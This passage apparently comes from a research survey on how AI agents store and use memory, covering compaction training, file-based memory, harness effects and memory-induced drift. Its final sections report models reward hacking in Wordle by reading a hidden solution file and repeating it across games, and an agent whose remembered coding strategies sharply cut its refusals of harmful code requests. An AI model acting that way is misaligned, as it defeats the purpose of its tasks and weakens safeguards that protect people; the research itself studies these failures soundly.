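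Chen and colleagues judge familiarity by how well the model predicts the text that describes the environment. By that measure, notes in plain English are probably familiar, especially if the model wrote them, and narrowing may be less of a problem. But the shortened refund note is also in plain English, and its familiar wording doesn't help the agent predict what will happen if it follows the note.

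### Memory-R2 and learning from two conversations

The best direct evidence for a general memory skill comes from *Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026), a successor to Memory-R1. *Memory-R2* trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on only two LoCoMo conversations, with 328 questions about them. The same model extracts facts from each part of a conversation and manages the memory by inserting, updating or deleting entries. During training, a larger model with fixed weights, GPT-OSS-120B, answers the questions from the finished memory. The reward is the word overlap between its answers and the reference answers, minus a penalty for an oversized memory.

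Their main change to training adds comparisons between attempts that start from the same memory. After several sessions, 16 attempts at one conversation have 16 different memories, so a good edit to a damaged memory can score worse than a poor edit to a sound one. The researchers therefore save some of the intermediate memories and rerun a single session several times from each one. They combine these comparisons with the usual ones over whole conversations. Training begins with conversations cut to 8 sessions and moves on to 16 and then 32.

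With a trained 7-billion-parameter model giving the answers, the system scored 50.6 for word overlap on seven other LoCoMo conversations, compared with 43.1 for Memory-R1. With GPT-OSS-120B answering, it scored 49.7. Training with ordinary GRPO instead lowered that score to 46.6. Skipping the shorter conversations and starting training with 32 sessions lowered it to 24.1 and raised the share of needed evidence missing from memory from 6.7 to 46.5 percent, because the model's early errors spoil everything it builds on them.

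The trained model also scored higher than the untrained one on three other benchmarks, LongMemEval, MSC-Self-Instruct and MemBench, without further training. On one version of LongMemEval, Yan and colleagues report an increase from 27.9 to 50.6. The second number matches their overall LoCoMo score, so it may be an error, but they describe similar gains on the other tests. Two conversations can contain at most a tiny fraction of the facts in these benchmarks, so the model must have learned something about storing facts that applies to new people and topics.

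Whether the model learned to judge memories is less clear, because its instructions already contain many of the relevant rules. The manager's prompt warns that the search may return unrelated memories and tells the model to verify that an entry concerns the same person and topic before changing it. The model may delete an entry only when new information explicitly contradicts it. The answering prompt says to prefer the most recent memory when two conflict. The system also attaches a time and a reference to the original dialogue to each entry, which meets the requirement that source and age be visible. Training may have improved how well the model follows these rules, but the experiment doesn't show that it would apply them without the prompt.

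A rule can be general and still be wrong. Suppose an early note in the payment team's directory says that the refund test guards against double charges. The latest note, which the agent wrote after mistakenly ignoring the test's failures, says that ignoring them has caused no trouble. An agent that prefers recent memories will follow the latest note. A better rule would weigh a memory's source and evidence as well as its age, but training on questions about people's hobbies and travels would do little to teach a model that rule.

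### From new tasks to accumulated memories

These experiments change different things between training and testing, but none changes everything that separates a new agent from one with months of notes.

| Evidence | What was new in the test | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Pruthi and colleagues | The order and combination of known functions | Notes that conflict or that nobody would classify in advance |
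| Xi and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | Tasks, tools and surroundings | Notes inherited from earlier episodes |
| Yan and colleagues, on Memory-R2 | People, topics and sets of questions | Actions that rely on memory, beyond answering questions |

Inputs can also be new to an agent because they are longer than those it trained on. Mem-α succeeds on texts many times longer than its training material, which shows that an agent can keep storing information for longer than it practised. But an agent that can store 200 accurate updates can still mishandle a single false note at the third update.

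The payment team's agent uses the same tools on the same code for three months, so in some respects its situation is much closer to training than Sokoban is to a web shop. If its notes mostly describe ordinary project facts, the large gains within single environments are the better comparison. The poor transfer between environments becomes more relevant if the notes change what the task requires, as a mistaken belief about test accounts did.

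Researchers could use the twelve kinds of note to test for the general skill. In training, the agent would have to ask a person about their outdated instruction and check its own current inferences against the code. The researchers would leave out the agent's outdated inferences, which it should discard before investigating again. Since no training note calls for that response, an agent that gave it without instructions in the prompt would have combined what it learned about source and age. If it asked a person who never made the claim, or checked the code but kept the old conclusion, it would have learned two habits without learning to combine them into the rule.

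## Does the skill survive a change in how memory is stored?

An agent that has learned to check a note's source and age should be able to do so whether the note is in a file, a database or a summary. This matters because interfaces change. OpenAI is moving Codex from compaction towards searchable notes, and the payment team might one day copy its MEMORY.md into a database. The direct test is to train an agent with one memory interface and then give it another. Few researchers have set out to do this, but several have done it as a side comparison. The clearest case comes from work on compaction.

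### How CompactionRL trains an agent to continue from its own summary

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, describe the method that the developers of GLM-5.2 used for compaction training. Let C be the number of tokens the context may hold and |h_t| the length of the history at step t. The program asks for a summary when the remaining space falls below a threshold T:

C − |h_t| < T

Li and colleagues set T at 10,240 tokens. C was 64,000 tokens for GLM-4.7-Flash, a model with 30 billion parameters, and 80,000 for GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion. The request for a summary is always the same. It asks for the user's requests, the files examined or changed, the errors and how the agent dealt with them, the pending tasks and the next step. The agent in training writes the summary S_t itself, and the program then builds a new context:

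system prompt + S_t in a fixed template + the last two turns, word for word

A turn is one action and its result. The agent can compact up to three times per attempt, so it can work through about four windows of text.

Each attempt therefore consists of several segments, each either work or a summary. Every segment receives the same reward, which depends on whether the agent solved the task. Li and colleagues don't score the quality of summaries separately because a hand-made measure might miss details that later work needs.

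Splitting the attempt creates a problem with credit. CompactionRL uses PPO, and in its version the influence of the final result on an earlier token shrinks by a factor γλ, slightly below 1, for each token in between. The trainer processes the segments separately, so without a correction it would treat the reward as if it arrived at the end of every segment. The last action before the first compaction would then get as much credit as the action that finished the job. Li and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the advantages in segment s by

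(γλ)^N

where N is the number of tokens the agent wrote after that segment. Suppose γλ is 0.99995, and the agent follows its first segment with a 1,000-token summary and 20,000 tokens of further work. The weight of the reward for the last token in the first segment falls from 1 to 0.99995^21,000, or about 0.35. This is an approximation, because the second network's predictions in later segments don't feed back into earlier ones.

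Li and colleagues also weight every token equally in the update. Weighting every segment equally instead would give attempts with more compactions more influence.

### Turning compaction on and off

To see what this training added, Li and colleagues also trained both models with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an attempt ended when the context was full. They tested each version with and without compaction. The tests were 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

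| Model and training | SWE-bench, one window | SWE-bench, with compaction | Terminal-Bench, one window | Terminal-Bench, with compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, starting model | 47.3 | 50.5 | 14.6 | 13.5 |
| Trained without compaction | 52.5 | 48.2 | 16.9 | 12.4 |
| Trained with compaction | – | 56.0 | – | 20.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, starting model | 57.8 | 59.8 | 18.0 | 21.3 |
| Trained without compaction | 58.3 | 62.5 | 20.2 | 23.6 |
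| Trained with compaction | 59.1 | 66.4 | – | 26.2 |

After ordinary training, turning on compaction lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's SWE-bench score by 4.3 points, even though compaction gives an agent more room to work. This left the model 2.3 points below where it had started. Training had made it better at coding in one context window but apparently worse at coding across several. The 2.3-point gap is only about five tasks out of 200, but the Terminal-Bench scores follow the same pattern.

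By contrast, ordinary training raised GLM-4.5-Air's SWE-bench score by almost nothing in a single context window but by 2.7 points with compaction, so some of what it learned did carry over. This may be because the larger model is more adaptable, or because Li and colleagues had first trained it to imitate a stronger model's work. Two models aren't enough to tell. Both did best after training with compaction.

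Practice could help an agent write better summaries or make better use of them. Li and colleagues separated these effects by training with compaction but excluding the summary tokens from the update. On SWE-bench, GLM-4.7-Flash reached 54.5, so most of its improvement over ordinary training came from learning to continue from a summary. On Terminal-Bench it stayed at 12.4, so all of the improvement there depended on learning to write summaries.

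Practising compaction was not enough by itself, however. Li and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with SUPO, an earlier method that uses the same kind of compaction but compares whole attempts with one another, as GRPO does. That model scored 61.8 on SWE-bench, and one trained with CompactionRL but without equal weight for each token scored 60.0. Both scored below the model that had never practised compaction, which scored 62.5. An agent can practise compaction thousands of times and gain little if training credits the wrong tokens.

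The content of the summaries matters about as much as training does. In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept the untrained GLM-4.7-Flash as the working agent and had other models write its summaries. The agent solved 50.5 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with its own summaries, 49.0 percent with summaries from an older Qwen model, and 55.5 percent with summaries from Qwen3.5-27B, which is nearly as many as it solved after the full training. The interface was the same in all three cases, and the agent had no practice with summaries from any of these models.

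The skill also transfers poorly to work in a single window. With compaction off, the trained GLM-4.5-Air solved 59.1 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, against 66.4 percent with it on. Much of that drop may be due to having less room for context. In a fairer comparison, which used a single window of 160,000 tokens, the compaction-trained model scored 61.8 on SWE-bench, below the 64.0 of a model trained in a window of that size, but it led on Terminal-Bench by 24.2 to 22.1. Li and colleagues conclude that the gains don't consistently transfer to work without compaction.

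Smaller changes did much less harm. Shrinking the trained model's window from 80,000 tokens to 32,000 lowered its SWE-bench score to 63.0, while dropping the two turns kept word for word lowered it only to 66.0. An agent that has learned to work from summaries evidently doesn't need them to appear at a particular point or with exactly the same context around them.

### Two other ways to train compaction

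Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, report a similar pattern with Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model. They gave agents 128,000 tokens in total, either in one window or in several shorter ones with compaction in between. A model trained in the full window did well there but did considerably worse when shorter windows forced it to compact. A model trained with 32,000-token windows and the RECAP method scored between 60 and 63 percent on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, with windows from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens.

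RECAP gives the agent a more direct signal than the final reward. After each compaction, the trainer compares the model's next-word probabilities given the summary with those given the full history. Training rewards summaries that keep the two close, and it also moves the agent's later actions towards those it would have taken with the full history. With both the summary and action signals, the model solved 51.1 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 46.8 percent when trained on task rewards alone. Either signal by itself added about a percentage point or less. RECAP is limited as a way of teaching judgement because its standard is the agent's own behaviour with the full history. If the agent would have trusted an outdated instruction in that history, RECAP rewards a summary that leads it to trust the same instruction.

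Both of these methods use a token count to decide when to compact. *AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose when, such as after it has located a bug and is about to fix it. The change to the interface is small, but the starting model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely compacted before it had to, even with the rules in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a stronger model review the agent's work as it ran and replace poor decisions, summaries and next steps with better ones. After training to imitate 1,052 of these corrected runs, the agent compacted in 44.3 percent of tasks. Reinforcement learning on task success then raised that to 58.5 percent.

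The trained agent solved 39.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified, up from 30.4 percent. It had trained on sequences of at most 32,000 tokens, yet it beat the starting model both in a 256,000-token window and when the program forced compaction at 16,000 tokens. But when money is no constraint, most of the improvement seems to come from better coding rather than memory. Zhang and colleagues ran the same trained agent while ignoring its requests to compact. With a budget of $4.00 per task, its score fell by only 1.9 points. With $0.10, it fell by 19.9 points, because long contexts are expensive.

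### Ordinary files and dedicated tools

*CompactionRL* and *RECAP* change whether an agent compacts at all. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* compares compaction with two other interfaces, ordinary files and a set of special memory tools. Its researchers, at the Chinese retailer JD.com, built a training suite called Coding Agent Memory Gym with four environments:

- **Shop.** The agent makes six purchases in separate sessions, and a later purchase depends on something from an earlier one, such as a preferred colour. Some tasks include a preference that the customer later changes, or stale and unrelated records.
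- **Coding.** The agent repairs a fault in a software repository, and hidden tests check the repair.
- **DeepResearch.** The agent searches a fixed collection of pages and answers a question. Another language model judges the answer.
- **AutoResearch.** The agent builds and improves a machine-learning model for a given dataset.

The agent has a folder that lasts for the whole episode and one general tool, a command line, that it can use to write, search and read files. When the context fills up or a shopping session ends, the program prompts the agent to write a file of at most 8,192 bytes called CONTINUATION.md. The program then clears the conversation and gives the agent the file's location, but leaves the agent to open it. The agent may keep other notes in the folder.

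The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B for 12,800 episodes, split evenly among the environments. The reward came almost entirely from the tasks, with small penalties for invalid actions, which in some environments included failed attempts to save the continuation file. They also trained the same model with CompactionRL, and separately with the six tools that an earlier method, AgeMem, provides for storing, retrieving and managing memories. The table gives success rates, in percent, on 128 new tasks from each environment.

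| Memory | Shop | Coding | DeepResearch | AutoResearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files, no training | 11.6 | 10.9 | 36.7 | 10.2 | 17.4 |
| Special tools (AgeMem) | 16.7 | 26.6 | 28.1 | 29.7 | 25.3 |
| Compaction (CompactionRL) | 97.5 | 19.5 | 50.8 | 24.2 | 48.0 |
| Files | 97.1 | 26.6 | 55.5 | 38.3 | 54.4 |

Files' lead over compaction looks real. When the researchers repeated both training runs five times, files averaged 55.3 (standard deviation 2.9) and compaction averaged 47.1 (standard deviation 3.5). The two are equal on Shop, so a short summary is evidently enough to preserve a customer's preferences.

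The agent trained with special memory tools tried to use them in only 53 of 261,941 training responses, and just one correctly formed call ran. It still matched the file-trained agent on Coding. A 4-billion-parameter model can therefore improve from 10.9 to 26.6 percent on these repairs with almost no use of memory tools, so the Coding scores are weak evidence about memory.

### Why the model took to files

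The researchers think the special tools failed because they were unlike anything the model had been trained on, whereas file commands had appeared throughout its original training. They checked this with surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a piece of text is to a model. If the model gives a token probability p, the token's surprisal is −ln p, measured in nats. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0.

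The untrained model's loss averaged 0.076 nats per token on a command to read a saved file and about 0.474 on the equivalent call to a special tool. The difference compounds with length, so for 20-token commands, the model would produce the exact file command with probability e^(−20 × 0.076), or about one time in five, and the exact tool call about one time in 13,000. Other wordings could do the same job, so the odds of using memory at all would be higher. Still, these figures show how an agent might try a tool so rarely that it never learns to use it.

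The gap was smaller for storing notes (0.205 nats per token) and close to zero for revising them (0.020). Giving the command-line tool a meaningless name changed surprisal by at most 0.013. When the researchers put the special tools into the model's usual format for tool calls, revising and deleting notes became very slightly less surprising than with files, but the gap for reading grew. So the familiarity of files helps mainly with saving and finding notes.

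This head start grew with training. The researchers counted complete chains, in which the agent saves something, retrieves it later, and then uses a saved fact in its work. They excluded the continuation file because the program prompts for it. The share of episodes with a complete chain rose from 8.0 percent in the first quarter of training to 20.9 percent in the last, while the agent with special tools never completed one.

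Two further experiments suggest that unfamiliar tools hurt performance and that training can partly make up for this. The first used AgeMem's original training method, which works in stages and directly rewards good use of the tools. The average rose from 25.3 to 38.7 percent, and 14.1 percent of episodes contained a complete chain. Nearly half of the original gap to files therefore came from the training method. In the second experiment, the agent kept its files but had to change them through a single editing tool with its own format. This removed none of the agent's abilities, but it averaged 48.6 percent, about six points below the file-trained agent. That difference is twice the standard deviation between training runs. Even after training, the program rejected 11.7 percent of the agent's responses as malformed.

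### Changing the interface after training

In all of these comparisons, the agents trained with the interface they later used. The results show how easily a model learns each interface, but they don't test whether the skill transfers between interfaces. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* includes one test of transfer, in which the fully trained agent could use only the continuation file and no other notes. The agent's success rate on Shop fell from 97.1 percent to zero.

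Forgetting alone can't explain the Shop score of zero. The score counts each completed purchase, and the agent failed to complete even the first, which depends on nothing earlier. According to the researchers, it kept trying to write files when this was no longer allowed. In a sample run under normal conditions, the agent saves a note about the product just before it clicks the buy button in the first session. If that order had become a fixed habit, an agent that couldn't save the note might never have clicked the button.

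An agent trained with only the continuation file learned to put everything there and averaged 41.8 percent over the four environments, so the restricted interface was usable. The abrupt restriction hurt performance only in the environment where writing extra notes had become most routine. In the other three, the abruptly restricted agent did better than the one that had trained with the restriction.

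The outside tests used the same interface with different tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the trained 4-billion-parameter agent solved 15.8 percent, up from 7.6 percent before training, and a 9-billion version solved 27.6 percent, up from 14.8. On MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 machine-learning competitions, the smaller agent won one medal, up from none, and the larger won two, up from one. The researchers emphasize that their agents rival untrained models many times larger, but that comparison depends heavily on the test conditions. Jiang and colleagues measured 45.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified for the same untrained 4-billion-parameter model, with compaction at 32,000 tokens and up to 200 steps, so the choice of harness affected the score far more than the training did.

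### Does the agent use what the files contain?

An agent could learn to write and open memory files routinely without gaining anything from the text in them. One sample run in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* comes close to this. An AutoResearch agent reached the end of its context after fifteen actions without a working program, and saved a continuation file with the template unfilled, so the line for its objective read "OBJECTIVE". The file was accepted because it wasn't empty. After the reset, the agent opened the file, found nothing useful, and found the bug by inspecting its old code instead. The episode earned a high reward, and every response in it, including the useless note, was included in the training data.

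To find out how common such empty routines are, the researchers paused trained agents just after their first context reset and continued each run in three ways. One copy kept its memory files, one had blank files, and one had files containing text of similar length from a different task in the same environment. Everything else was identical. Blank files lowered the success rate by an average of 14.1 points and mismatched files by 11.5 points, and both lowered it in all four environments.

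So the agents do rely on the files' contents, because nothing else changed. Blanking the files lowered scores most in Shop, by 29.4 points. Once a Shop session ends, the customer's earlier choices are available only in those files, whereas a coding agent can look at the repository again.

The experiment is less informative about judgement. An agent that followed every note blindly should do worse with another task's notes than with blank files, because the notes would mislead it. On average, the mismatched notes lowered scores slightly less than blank files did. Perhaps the agents often noticed that the notes were about something else and ignored them. But the notes may also have been useful by accident. For example, a note from another shopping task might happen to name the right colour. The largest loss from mismatched notes was 16.7 points, in DeepResearch, so in Shop they must have lowered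 the score by at least 12 points less than blank files did. Notes about a different product or repository are also easy to recognize as irrelevant. The payment team's note about refund tests concerns the right project and the right test, and separate experiments are needed to test harmful notes of that kind.

The Coding results also show that an agent can use the format correctly and still fail the task. In 94 of the 128 test episodes, the agent's context filled up at least once. It saved and reopened its continuation file in all 94, but solved only 12 of those tasks, compared with 22 of the 34 that fitted in one window. Longer tasks are usually harder, and most of the failures were wrong repairs, so problems with memory didn't necessarily cause them. But a developer who monitored only whether the agent wrote and read its files would have missed these failures.

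### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

A commercial model's scores have also differed widely between two interfaces. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules an agent must work out by playing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, at $19,000.

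Astra may have done better because the memory system was familiar, but the adapter also gives it more information. An agent that still has its earlier reasoning relies less on notes, and would probably do better even if the arrangement were new to it. The two harnesses also differ in compaction, so the scores don't separate these effects. OpenAI hasn't said which harness resembles Astra's training, though it did train the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to compact.

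TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7 percent with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points above its result with the Standard harness at maximum effort. If the lowest setting leaves little hidden reasoning to preserve, most of the advantage must come from another part of the adapter, such as how it keeps and compacts the conversation. The result doesn't show whether this part helps because it is familiar to the model or because it loses less information.

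OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra, also scored about three times as high with retained reasoning and compaction. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness. Here too, OpenAI turned on both settings together. To isolate the effect of familiarity, researchers would have to turn them on one at a time, then repeat the test with a model that had never trained with either, giving both models the same information.

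### What an unfamiliar interface costs

Leaving Astra aside, how much a new interface hurts performance depends on what the agent has to do differently. Changing the size of the window or the number of recent turns lowered a trained agent's score by three or four points at most. The effect of adding compaction to an agent that had never practised it ranged from a loss of about four points to a gain of about four. The worst result, on Shop, came from removing an action that the agent had learned to perform at a particular moment.

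If the payment team moved its notes to a database, the agent might therefore search them well but still lose time trying to open MEMORY.md. Nobody has published a test of the same trained agent with the same notes in two kinds of storage. The test would be easy to run, but researchers would have to make sure that both versions returned the same notes for each task. Otherwise, a better search could be mistaken for a better-trained agent.

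Unfamiliarity with an interface also takes comparatively little compute to fix. GLM-4.7-Flash learned to work with compaction in 180 training steps, which took 15 hours on 64 processors, and the file-trained 4-billion-parameter agent needed about 20 hours on eight. A developer knows which interfaces its product supports and can train on each before release, but it can't do the same with its customers' notes.

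## Do the contents of memory change how an agent behaves?

The experiment with blank and mismatched memory files counted only finished tasks. It provides little evidence about conduct, such as how many checks an agent runs, which requests it refuses, or whether it takes a shortcut the user would object to. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 examine conduct more directly, using memory in plain, readable form.

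Memory is meant to have some influence on what an agent does. If an agent has noted that the payment team's lead engineer likes small changes, it should still make small changes next month. Influence becomes a problem when a note affects an unrelated decision, or when the agent keeps following it after the facts have changed.

### Personal habits and professional settings

Suppose a user asks an agent to set up fraud screening for an online shop's flash sale. The agent's memory contains a few facts about his home life, including that he thinks one coat of paint should always be enough and that he keeps a lean pantry. To set up the screening tool, the agent must choose how many verification passes to run, from one to three, and how much spare capacity to reserve, with "lean" as the smallest option. The facts about his home life are no reason to choose fewer passes or less spare capacity.

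This is one of 105 scenarios in MemDrift, a benchmark that *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses to test whether such memories change an agent's choices anyway. It covers five traits (impatience, thrift, a liking for simplicity, tolerance of risk and self-reliance) in seven professional fields, with three scenarios for each pairing of trait and field. Each scenario comes with two sets of five or six memories, one reflecting the trait and the other containing neutral facts about everyday life. The two sets have the same format and are similar in length.

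The researchers ran each model five times with neutral memories, five times with biased ones, and five times with neither. Let P* be the settings that matter for safety, security, performance or compliance, and D_b the ones that were worse with biased memories than with none. The degradation rate is

r_b = |D_b| / |P*|

The rate for neutral memories, r_n, is calculated the same way, and the drift is Δ = r_b − r_n. For example, in a scenario about merging product catalogues, an agent without these memories chose comprehensive validation, deep duplicate detection and a snapshot for undoing the merge. With biased memories, it chose quick validation and a weaker duplicate check but kept the snapshot, so the degradation rate was 2/3.

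All eight models drifted. Their degradation rates were 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories but only 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones, so the presence of memory alone explains little of the effect.

These numbers measure how susceptible the models are, not how often drift happens in practice. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the scenarios and revised them over four attempts to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible, and the researchers kept the best attempt. On a five-point scale, the average drift score rose from 1.86 at the first attempt to 3.88 at the last. People then checked that the biased memories were irrelevant to the task.

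The revisions could also add words from the tools to the memories, as in the lean pantry example. To remove this overlap, Dabas and colleagues tested each scenario with memories from another scenario that had the same trait but shared no terms with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's drift fell only from 0.742 to 0.632, but GPT-5.4's fell from 0.430 to 0.177, so more than half of GPT-5.4's drift depended on memories tailored to the tool.

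In another test, a simulated user mentioned the habits in a short chat, and one of three memory systems (Mem0, MemPalace or SimpleMem) selected what to store and retrieve. The drift persisted, and the systems often left out the personal setting and stored the habit as a general preference, much as the payment team's agent lost the "until" when it shortened its note. This test also leans towards the worst case, because the simulated user was told to phrase habits so that they would survive summarizing.

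The researchers also scanned 6,062 real tools and flagged 608 as having settings that memories might influence. They then put 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools through the same process of writing and revising memories. GPT-5.2 drifted on 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. With one tool, it made a software project public instead of private, although the code fell under health-privacy rules.

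### Memories that act like instructions

To find out why drift occurs, Dabas and colleagues looked inside Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) are open to inspection. They filled in each tool call up to the critical setting, so that the model's next token would decide it. They then told the model outright to embody a trait in all its tool calls, or to do the opposite, and recorded the average activations in each case. The difference gives a direction v for that trait:

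v = (average with the trait) − (average with its opposite)

Let a_M be the activations with a set of memories M and a_0 those with no such memories. The movement along the direction is

((a_M − a_0) · v) / |v|

For all five traits, biased memories moved the activations further towards the trait than neutral ones did. The researchers then pushed the activations the opposite way in 66 scenarios where biased memories had worsened the setting. This restored the correct value in 49 of them (74 percent). They calculated the direction for each scenario from the other scenarios, so the direction was never fitted to the scenario it was tested on.

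The model therefore seems to process a story about one coat of paint partly as if someone had told it to cut corners. The second experiment is weaker evidence for this than the first, because pushing a model towards thoroughness might raise a setting regardless of what had lowered it. Both experiments also used only one model. Shared words explain some of the effect here too, but replacing them with synonyms lowered the drift only from 0.331 to 0.237.

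The defences partly worked. A system prompt that told GPT-5.4 to judge the relevance of each memory and ignore irrelevant ones lowered its degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, closing about two-fifths of the gap to the 0.07 rate for neutral memories. A separate filter, run by a small model, removed every biased memory in MemDrift, where the personal and professional facts are easy to tell apart. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61.0 percent of the relevant memories and let through 10.3 percent of the irrelevant ones. In one of these cases, the user follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer, which is relevant to meal planning because it implies vegetarianism.

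Dabas and colleagues suspect that training rewards personalization heavily and rarely penalizes using a memory where it doesn't belong, but they didn't test this. If they are right, rewarding models for completing tasks where the notes are useful would do little to fix the problem and could make it worse. They propose adding scenarios like theirs to training.

### Old experience in a changed environment

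A note can also be relevant but out of date. In *GLOVE*, Yin and Du (2026) let agents gather experience in one environment, then changed the environment twice and had the agents continue with the same task. In their version of WebShop, clicking "Buy Now" opens an advertising page where only one button completes the purchase, and each change moved that button. In FrozenLake, a grid that the agent must cross without falling into a hole, each change moved the holes.

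The table shows GPT-4o's percentage success rates over 20 rounds. Each cell gives the rate before the changes, after the first and after the second. MemoryBank lets old memories fade, while Voyager and Generative Agents refine or reflect on what they store. GLOVE is an added module that checks memories against the environment.

| Memory system | WebShop | WebShop with GLOVE | FrozenLake | FrozenLake with GLOVE |
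|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 15, 5, 0 | – | 0, 5, 0 | – |
| Plain retrieval | 85, 0, 0 | 85, 85, 95 | 85, 0, 0 | 80, 75, 80 |
| MemoryBank | 85, 20, 20 | 100, 90, 85 | 80, 0, 45 | 80, 70, 65 |
| Voyager | 85, 0, 0 | 80, 90, 95 | 85, 0, 0 | 85, 85, 75 |
| Generative Agents | 80, 0, 0 | 75, 95, 95 | 80, 15, 0 | 80, 80, 85 |

Most of the agents fell from 80 or 85 percent to zero. But the agent without memory also scored 5 percent or less after each change, so the agents with outdated memories mostly lost their advantage and ended up little worse off than with no memory. In a third task, in which a car must climb a hill, GPT-4o did fairly well without memory, and weakening the car's engine did little harm to its agents that used memory.

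Old experience hurt performance when agents could not see that the task had changed. In another WebShop test, the request for a "warm color" stayed the same, but the rewarded answer switched from yellow to red. The agent without memory scored 87.5 after the switch. Three of the four agents with memory scored 75, and the fourth scored 81.2. GLOVE raised the scores of three memory agents to between 93.8 and 98.8 but did not improve the score of Generative Agents.

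GLOVE treats a memory as a hypothesis. It compares the result of each action with the stored results of the same action in the same situation. If the new result was rare in the past, and this happens several times in a row, GLOVE repeats the action to gather fresh results and replaces the old memories with them. When an action always has the same result, one repetition is enough. When the result varies among K possibilities, Yin and Du show that the number of repetitions α is sufficient if

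α ≥ 2(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

where δ is the acceptable chance of error and ε the acceptable total difference between the estimated and true probabilities. For a test that sometimes passes and sometimes fails, K is 2. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, which puts the failure rate within ten percentage points, the formula gives 220 runs. That may be affordable for a quick software test, but it is out of the question for refunds to customers. For actions that an agent can't safely repeat, GLOVE hides the contradicted memory and waits for evidence from later work. In FrozenLake this delayed recovery from episode 26 to 32 after one change and from 45 to 54 after the other.

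An agent can fail to learn from new failures partly because its memories keep it from trying an action that has become safe. In one experiment with the model Qwen3-30B, an agent used a simple rule that overwrites each memory with the latest result. It succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts after the first change. The agent had learned that moving down led to a hole. The second change made that move safe, but the agent never moved down in 381 moves, so it didn't find out. It failed all 20 attempts, while an agent with GLOVE succeeded in 15.

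The payment team's note about refund tests could persist in the same way. An agent that ignores every failure never finds the real fault that would contradict the note. GLOVE might not help, because it needs a visible consequence. Yin and Du acknowledge that no method based on experience can detect a change that leaves all the feedback the same.

### Shortcuts that carry over from game to game

In the FrozenLake case, memory discouraged an action the agent should have taken, but memory can also preserve an action the agent should avoid. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, studied this with reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies a task's formal requirements while violating its purpose. They gave models simple games and access to a set of files, and hid the solution in one of them. A program flagged any attempt to read that file, so the results didn't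 depend on another model's judgement.

In the memory experiment, each model played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, and kept everything from earlier games in its context. The researchers repeated this 20 times per model. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found the solution file, often only after several games, and then kept using it. Roth and colleagues write that once a model hacks, "it almost certainly hacks again". Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 never hacked in this setup.

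The experiment's baseline is each model's overall rate of hacking, which was well below its rate after a first hack. Some of that gap would appear even if memory had no effect on an agent's inclination to cheat, because an agent that remembers where the file is doesn't have to find it again. In a hypothetical example, an agent has a 10 percent chance of finding the file in any game and always uses it once it knows where to look. If it starts each game afresh, it will cheat in an average of one game out of ten. If it remembers earlier games, the chance that it cheats in game n is 1 − 0.9^n, so it will cheat in an average of about 4.1 of the first ten games.

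In a separate experiment with single games, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file every time the system prompt told them where it was, but never when they had to find it themselves. This suggests that having to search for the file held them back. A note giving its location might therefore have been enough to make them use it, although a system prompt carries more authority than a note.

Whether this is cheating is partly a matter of interpretation. The Wordle prompt didn't forbid reading other files, and Roth and colleagues accept that an agent may open one out of curiosity. But the models sometimes reasoned explicitly about exploiting what they had found, and some hacking continued in single games even when the prompt prohibited it. Memory training could strengthen the habit, since rewarding wins also rewards remembering whatever led to them.

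### Ordinary work and refusals

Memories of harmless work can lead an agent to refuse fewer harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarize the strategies it had learned. They then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. The agent refused 99.4 percent of the requests without them and 54.4 percent with them. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

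The comparison was with no memory, so it doesn't separate the effect of the strategies' content from the effect of having extra text about programming in the context. A neutral set of notes of the same length, like the one in MemDrift, would have helped separate the two. A reminder that the memories were "for reference only" and that the agent must decide for itself raised the refusal rate to 66.9 percent, recovering just over a quarter of the loss.

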